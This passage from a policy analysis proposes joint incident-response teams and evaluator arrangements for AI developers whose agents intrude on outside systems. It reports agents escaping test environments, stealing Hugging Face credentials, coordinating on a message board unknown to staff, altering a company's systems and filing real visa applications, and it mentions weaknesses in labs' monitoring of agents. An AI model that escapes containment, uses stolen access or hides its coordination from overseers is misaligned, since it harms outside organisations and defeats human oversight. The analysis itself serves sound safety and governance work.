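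The second condition is a problem for Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. An Accenture evaluator who criticised Anthropic harshly could put that business at risk, even if the evaluation fee stayed the same. Anthropic's direct funding doesn't by itself break the letter's rule on payment, which covers only rewards that depend on the result. Anthropic defended the funding by citing the "importance and urgency of this work", which explains why it didn't wait for pooled money but doesn't address the objection about the joint business.

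According to AFP, David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, and other critics doubt that METR is independent, since it has ties to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it accepts no pay for risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models. These statements address payment well, but personal ties less well. If METR works at both companies, OpenAI may also worry that its secrets could reach Anthropic through those ties, even if METR's reports are fair.

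The main complaint about OpenAI is that its terms fall short of Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, Mother Jones reports. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If other employees contact the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. thezvi also objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

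OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

The critics are right that this isn't employee-level access, since an employee can talk to a colleague without involving the company first. The projects may still find important problems. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and Apollo's team, if it works full-time, will have more than 20 times as many working days as the researchers who studied the July intrusion.

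For incident response, though, the limits on whom an assessor can speak to matter more than the number of days. An assessor who could speak only to approved researchers would probably not have heard about the agents' message board in June, when even OpenAI's incident response leaders hadn't heard about it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the July intrusion.

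The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their chats with the researcher on the messaging app Signal to disappear. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

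OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described publicly. They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details of what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied leaking intellectual property. The researchers' letter said he had taken care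 to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what was in the messages. Both sides could be partly right, because a policy can be clear in general but hard to apply to a particular sentence. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand and control. To explain that danger fully, a researcher might have to describe the design, which is one of the company's most valuable secrets. Reuters describes this overlap as a key sticking point in the access talks between evaluators and developers.

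A liaison officer's contacts inside a host company would face the same difficulty, usually with less time to think. They need written examples of what they may say, and someone who can decide doubtful cases within minutes. They should also use a channel that both organisations record. If messages disappear, an innocent employee cannot prove what they sent, even though deleting messages may be a sensible precaution against hackers.

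The host should then promise not to punish good-faith mistakes made in that channel. OpenAI's leaders said they would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of such mistakes. But Wang warned that staff who work closely with outside safety groups now fear they could be next. An engineer who believes her may consult a lawyer before telling an evaluator about a stolen password. It is unclear how many OpenAI staff share this fear.

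### One evaluator inside two companies

METR has already held findings from one developer that could have been useful to another. By mid-August it had found weaknesses in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitoring of their own agents. OpenAI received the full account of its own weaknesses, but Anthropic's engineers could read only the public summary, published on 22 October. It is unclear whether Anthropic had any of the same weaknesses.

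A live incident would be harder to handle. Suppose METR's team at OpenAI is reading records from the training run and finds that an agent has a working password for one of Anthropic's servers. Other METR employees are in Anthropic's offices at the time.

METR should first tell OpenAI and ask it to warn Anthropic, and nothing in the reported terms prevents this. But OpenAI might want to investigate for a few days before telling a rival. OpenAI's outline of METR's work refers to "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" and doesn't mention warnings to other companies. Apollo's published terms are more detailed, but they concern two reports. If Anthropic needs to change a password, it can't wait months to learn that from a report.

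OpenAI's protocols also provide for "responsible disclosure periods". In ordinary security work, such a period gives the owner of a flawed system time to fix it before the public learns of the flaw. In this case the server at risk belongs to Anthropic, so delaying publication would protect Anthropic only if somebody warned it privately in the meantime.

METR would have more freedom in the opposite case, where it discovers at Anthropic that a Claude agent has a password for an OpenAI server. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms that METR may publish assessments of incidents at Anthropic without prior approval. The password doesn't obviously fall into any category that Anthropic may redact, unless it came from customer data. But publishing the discovery could help an attacker. A private call to OpenAI would be quicker and safer, but the reported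 terms don't cover it. Anthropic might well accept the call because METR could publish most of the same facts anyway, but METR's staff shouldn't have to work this out during an attack.

The two METR teams also need rules on what they may tell each other. If they share freely, a METR employee at Anthropic could learn that the company is in danger and be unable to say so, much like the FBI staff inside the CIA's Bin Laden unit. If they share nothing, they may not notice that both companies have seen the same hostname. Developers will probably prefer strict separation because they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. METR could keep the teams apart but have both send urgent findings to one senior person who works at neither company.

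METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent for publishing across companies. It was an industry-level assessment, and the participating companies had no right to approve its publication. A report like this can warn every developer about a weakness that several of them share, but it is too slow for urgent fixes such as a same-day password change.

METR and the two developers could settle the urgent cases with a short clause in both agreements:

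> If the evaluator finds evidence that a developer's system has entered another organisation's systems, or has the means to do so, it will tell the developer's incident lead at once. Unless the developer confirms within two hours that it has warned the other organisation, the evaluator may send that organisation the hostname, account or credential, the relevant times and the incident lead's phone number. It will send nothing about the model, its training or its release.

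Each developer would give up some control over news of its own failures and in return hear sooner about any failure at the other that threatened it. Neither knows which of them will need the warning first. A developer that expects to cause more incidents than it suffers has less reason to sign, but it would find refusing awkward to explain.

The evaluator could be wrong, particularly if it relies on AI agents to read the logs. It should therefore send facts that the recipient can check, such as a hostname, and leave out its own theory of what happened. The two companies' incident leads should then deal with each other directly, because if METR helped run the response, it might later have to investigate its own decisions.

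An evaluator that holds secrets from two rivals is also a more attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public AI models and, in a separate incident, probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers might share more with an evaluator that kept the most sensitive findings on each host's devices, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI in the summer.

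A shared evaluator can also warn only the organisations it has contact with, and most victims of the 2026 incidents had no evaluator inside OpenAI. Hugging Face might get closer to a developer than most victims, because Anthropic said in October that the two were in talks about evaluation. Anyone Hugging Face sent would be well placed to recognise a stolen Hugging Face password in Anthropic's logs. But Anthropic's agents might attack Hugging Face, so Anthropic would have to decide before the evaluators started whether they could tell Hugging Face what they found.

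## Joint response teams staffed by several organisations

OpenAI's agents reached many organisations in 2026, most of which knew nobody at OpenAI to call. A joint response team could give such organisations one number to call. The team's members come from several organisations, and each member stays employed by their own organisation and can act only on its systems. The team exists before anything goes wrong, whereas emergency services form a unified command for a particular incident.

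### How a joint team would trace an attack

Suppose six AI developers each supply one member, and a coordinator whom none of them employs runs the desk. At 01:00 a model host that doesn't belong to the team reports a break-in. The team might then work like this:

1. At 01:10 the coordinator rings the host back on a published number to check that the caller is genuine. The host sends a hostname, a stolen key and the times of the attack, and the coordinator passes them to all six members.
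2. By 02:00 each member has searched their own company's logs. Five find nothing and say so. The sixth finds the hostname.
3. The sixth member rings the person on call at their company who can stop the agents. A member with delegated authority for short pauses stops the agents first and rings afterwards.
4. That company's incident lead calls the host directly. The coordinator tells the other five members that the team has found the source, and whether their own systems are at risk.
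5. The next day the team writes a shared timeline, lists other organisations the agents may have reached, and gives one person the job of warning each of them.

Even the five negative answers help the host, because it can stop pursuing those companies. But a negative answer is only reliable if the company searched thoroughly. In July, the stolen Hugging Face credentials sat in messages between OpenAI's agents for nine days before staff found them.

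Each member of a joint team needs permission to search their own company's logs and a tested phone number for someone who can stop a system at night. A policy officer with neither could only forward the coordinator's emails to colleagues. Cloud providers and testing contractors also hold evidence, but most incidents won't involve them, so they could answer from their own offices when the team calls.

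### Thirty seats or six

If six companies each send a liaison officer to each of the others, they need to fill 30 positions, five per company. A joint team with one position per company has only six. Staffing one position around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks (168 ÷ 40), before allowing for leave and sickness.

| Arrangement | Seats | People needed | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
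| Mutual postings between every pair, round the clock | 30 | 126 | 21 |
| One joint team, round the clock | 6 | About 25 | 4.2 |
| One coordinator round the clock, six members in office hours and on call at night | 7 | About 10 | 1.7 |

The gap widens as more companies join, because *n* companies need *n* × (*n* − 1) mutual postings but only *n* seats in a joint team. For ten companies, the number that signed the Paris call, round-the-clock cover would take 378 people with mutual postings and 42 with a joint team.

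The cheapest arrangement is probably good enough for most nights. One coordinator can stay awake to answer the phone, rather than six people, if the coordinator can wake the right member within a few minutes.

Joint teams lack much of the inside knowledge that embedded officers pick up. An officer who works in OpenAI's building can overhear a worried engineer or notice that a meeting has suddenly moved. Members of a joint team learn about OpenAI only from its member on the team, who may not know much.

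A joint team also makes confidentiality harder, because a developer that tells the whole team about a flaw is telling five rivals instead of the one it would tell through a single liaison officer. If it uses originator control, it has to decide how far each rival may pass the information on, and its lawyers may hold back more as a result. The coordinator can reduce this problem after a match by telling the other members only whether their own systems are at risk, as in the example.

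Direct relationships may also allow closer cooperation. Felstead argues that two developers working together can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise hands-on, while an intermediary is better suited to securing agreement on high-level principles and some information sharing. He was writing about safety research, but the same is probably true of a long investigation into why an agent misbehaved. Two companies that often share incidents could exchange officers as well as joining the team, which would add two seats rather than 30.

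### Older joint teams in policing and cybersecurity

Police forces and security agencies have filled the seats in different ways.

| Body | Who takes part | Whom they answer to | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, a US nonprofit | Company analysts and FBI staff who share offices in Pittsburgh | Their own employers | The FBI in its own cases, and companies on their own systems |
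| Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, at Europol in The Hague since 2014 | Cybercrime officers from police forces inside and outside the EU | Their national forces | National police |
| Industry 100, at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre since 2017 | Company staff, often part-time, whose employers keep paying them | The centre, for their work there | The centre, within its own powers |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA set up in 2021 | Companies and government agencies, mostly through online channels | Their own employers | Each participant on its own systems |

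The Pittsburgh alliance is the closest to the team in the example, because staff from rival companies sit with one another and with investigators. Europol's taskforce consists entirely of police. Its members choose cases together from a shared office, but Europol can't arrest anybody, so members have to persuade their own forces to act. Industry 100 is a secondment scheme, so its members don't represent their employers. Companies can take part in CISA's collaborative without seating staff in a shared office, but an online channel is a poor substitute for a duty officer if nobody has the job of replying.

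It is hard to tell how much any of these bodies achieves. Europol says its taskforce has helped bring down criminal networks, and the Pittsburgh alliance says its partnerships have prevented large financial losses. Both claims are self-reported, and police forces or banks might have got some of the same results by telephone. The number of people who join Industry 100 measures effort, and is weak evidence that the centre handled any incident better because of them.

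In a 2015 audit of the FBI's cyber programme, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau still had trouble sharing information with private companies, even though it had worked alongside company analysts in Pittsburgh for years. The audit covered the whole programme, so it isn't a judgement on the alliance itself, but one successful shared office evidently doesn't change how a large organisation deals with everyone else.

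In January 2025, CISA's collaborative published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, after two exercises with companies and agencies. The playbook deals mainly with attacks on AI systems and would need changes to cover incidents in which a developer's own agents are the attackers.

All four precedents differ from AI incidents in the same way, which limits their use as models. Banks and police forces work against the same criminals, so a bank loses little by sharing a suspicious account number. In an AI incident, someone at the desk may work for the company that caused it, and would have to volunteer evidence against their employer in front of its competitors.

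### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious candidate among existing AI bodies. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was the only major frontier developer outside the forum, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

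All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and threats, meaning attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them. They may also share what they learn about dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and the ability to act autonomously.

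The Frontier Model Forum reported in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The update gave no figures. The Forum also planned to try sharing with developers that aren't members. Felstead noted that very little was public about how the exchange works.

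The clearest reported use of the agreement is to detect Chinese competitors who train their own models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum for this in April 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The American companies object to this technique, called distillation, when it breaks their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. People familiar with the work said that uncertainty about antitrust law still limited what the companies shared.

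So rivals will share evidence about suspicious users when it suits them, as it did here because an outsider's copying was costing all three money. But a developer whose agents have just broken into another company has much less reason to tell the Forum.

It is unclear whether the Forum could handle a live incident. Its published descriptions mention legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, but no duty officer, emergency number or deadline for a reply. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026, which uses the same definitions as the NIST workshop slides, assigns incident response mainly to "the affected developer's" own technical, legal and security teams, with expected support from outsiders such as forensic consultants and government agencies. The agreement lets members use shared information for incident response, but the brief describes this as improving their plans in advance.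 The Forum may have emergency arrangements that it hasn't published.

The agreement's categories would also have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face intrusion. A description of how the agents escaped could count as information about a dangerous capability. The stolen credentials and the hostname are harder to classify, because the agreement defines threats as attacks on AI models, and the agents were attacking a company's servers. Even if the agreement were read broadly enough to cover them, OpenAI could have shared them only with five other members, which did not include Hugging Face.

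More recently, the Forum has worked on standards. In November it released a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which separately scores how much a jailbreak increases a model's ability to attack computers, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. A common scale could help a joint team decide which flaws to deal with first, though it rates flaws rather than incidents.

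Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has a similar plan. The alliance, which includes Nvidia, announced in August that it would create a Shared AI Findings Exchange for information about threats from agents (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). If the two schemes aren't connected, a model host might have to report the same stolen key twice.

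### Four developers and one faulty test

The incidents involving Irregular are the best test of whether a joint team would notice something that separate companies miss. Irregular is a contractor whose test environments mistakenly gave models access to the real internet, and four developers had incidents in these tests.

| Developer | What its models got into | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
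| Anthropic | Systems at three organisations | 30 July |
| Meta | One unnamed company, where the model changed internal systems | By 6 August |
| OpenAI | A real website | By 11 August |
| Google | Systems at three companies | 18 September |

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that all four disclosures concerned the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July. Before that confirmation, much of the public had heard about a series of models breaking out at different companies. Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment is mainly a supplier-management problem, and that four developers independently losing control of their models would have been much more alarming. As Constantin also says, the misconfiguration doesn't excuse what the models did, which included Meta's model altering a real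 company's systems.

The dates are less clear than the cause. Constantin places the incidents in May, while Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's dated back to April. Meta said Irregular notified it immediately after the incident, according to Financial Express' *How Meta’s AI breached a real-world corporate network*. If Meta meant immediately after the break-in, it may have known about two months before the other three developers and could have warned them. If it meant as soon as Irregular found the fault, all four learned at roughly the same time. The second reading fits Irregular's account better.

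On that reading, a joint team of developers would have had no report to work from in May or June, but it could still have improved their chances of finding out. Suppose each of the four, working alone, had a 20% chance of spotting by the end of June that its model had left the test. If all four shared what they found, each would have had about a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of learning of at least one such case. This assumes that the four chances were independent. They probably weren't, since all four developers relied on the same contractor to set up and record the tests, so the real gain would have been smaller.

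Irregular could see the pattern from late July. The developers may not have known about one another, since a contractor normally keeps its clients' business confidential. A news report, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026), had linked three of the companies by 11 August, but Google's case didn't become public for another 38 days.

A joint team could have compared the four cases in late July. Anthropic and Google each reported three affected organisations, and it is unclear whether they were the same three. A company that receives one notice from Anthropic and another from Google can't easily tell whether it had one intruder or two. The team could have merged the lists and sent each victim a single notice with all the relevant times and addresses. It could also have asked every other testing contractor to check for the same fault.

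The contractor matters more than any developer for connecting cases like these. Irregular could have connected them on its own if its contracts had allowed it to tell all its clients about a shared fault without naming the others. A clause allowing this would place almost no burden on developers, and they should probably add it whether or not they set up a joint team.

A team would also have to avoid seeing patterns where there are none. Financial Express listed Meta's case alongside the Hugging Face intrusion and the British government's test in July. In Irregular's tests, the models had internet access by accident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a closed environment, and the British institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. Fixing Irregular's network settings would not have prevented the other two. Members who can read their own companies' logs could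 distinguish such cases much more easily than a reporter working from four press statements.

### Who should run the desk

A joint team needs a host to employ the coordinator, keep the records and decide who may join. An industry body, a government or an independent nonprofit could serve as the host.

The leading industry proposal came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) called for a US standards body under federal oversight, modelled on FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator. Industry would provide most of the funding. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and later the US could require frontier models to pass the tests. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. According to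 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted a board with a majority of independent members and hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

The proposal would be of little help during an incident. Its only provision for events after release is that developers would work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities". It doesn't mention intrusions by agents during testing, which caused most of the trouble in 2026. A body with its own engineers and computers could add a response desk fairly easily, but developers might be reluctant to tell it that their agents have escaped if they expect the same body to rule on their next model. The Forum's brief similarly warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a formal duty to report. A response desk inside a standards body would need separate staff and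 a rule about what the testers may learn from it. Keeping the desk out of any talks on slowing development would also reduce the antitrust risk.

A draft executive order for the federal part of the plan then failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, Stan reports, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic turned to a version without government oversight. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them, according to Hindustan Times.

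The main objection to an industry host is that the largest companies would set the rules for everyone else. The head of Cohere raised this objection when he called the American developers a "cartel", The Straits Times reported. Hassabis's design partly addresses it. Any developer whose models score highly enough could join, models from start-ups and universities below that level would be exempt from testing, and the board would include open-source representatives. But the body would use its own benchmarks to decide who counts as a frontier developer, and the developers would initially help write its tests.

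The objection is weaker in one way for a response desk, because a warning about a stolen key can't keep a small company out of the market as strict testing rules can. Small companies could still lose out if the desk warns only its members or if membership costs too much. Staffing one seat around the clock takes 4.2 people, which is a tenth of the staff at a 42-person company but a negligible share at Google. The desk should therefore send free warnings to anyone at risk and let small companies answer from an on-call phone.

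A government host would have more authority. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to repair any harm. The Force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published voluntary practices for incident response. These efforts could grow into a joint team, but a reporting process only sends information to the government, and a website owner under attack also needs to receive information from it.

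Governments can also be victims. Between May and August, an Anthropic model that was practising on a copy of a government form found the real one and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The department processed none of them. If anyone there had recognised the first few as the work of an AI, an official at a joint desk could have told Anthropic that its model was using the real form.

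But companies have reason to be wary of a government host. TechCentral reports that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, showed that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. Critics feared that the government would keep that power even under his proposed body. A company that fears a shutdown may not call until it has a reassuring explanation. Foreign victims might also prefer not to depend on Washington. American companies' agents got into an Australian health portal and a German wiki, and neither country would want its warnings to wait for approval from a US defence official. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted even stronger government powers, and in June he argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal authority to block unsafe models. Such an agency could enforce an order to stop an agent, but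 companies would be more afraid to make the first call.

A nonprofit can't compel anyone to act, but it could include companies, governments and victims without belonging to any of them. The case for independence is strongest after the emergency. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that existing rules don't reliably lead to independent investigations of AI incidents or ensure that the rest of the industry learns from them. Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU, but the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation. A nonprofit that held the shared timeline could pass it to an investigator, but it shouldn't investigate its own handling of the response.

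The nonprofit's weak point is its funding. If the six largest developers pay for it, it may hesitate to press one of them for an answer, and smaller companies will suspect that it works for the large ones. Charging fees in proportion to revenue, taking a government grant and giving developers only a minority of board seats would help. Developers might then trust the nonprofit less with their secrets, but this drawback is limited because the desk mostly needs hostnames, keys and times.

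A nonprofit seems the best host for the first joint team, because most victims in 2026 were not frontier developers and an industry body would have little reason to prioritise those victims. Governments could hold seats and keep their own reporting rules. About ten people could run the team for a year, as in the cheapest staffing arrangement. The team should publish how many calls it received, how long each company took to answer, and how many victims it warned before they found the intrusion themselves. Otherwise, outsiders would again have to rely on the team's own account of its success.
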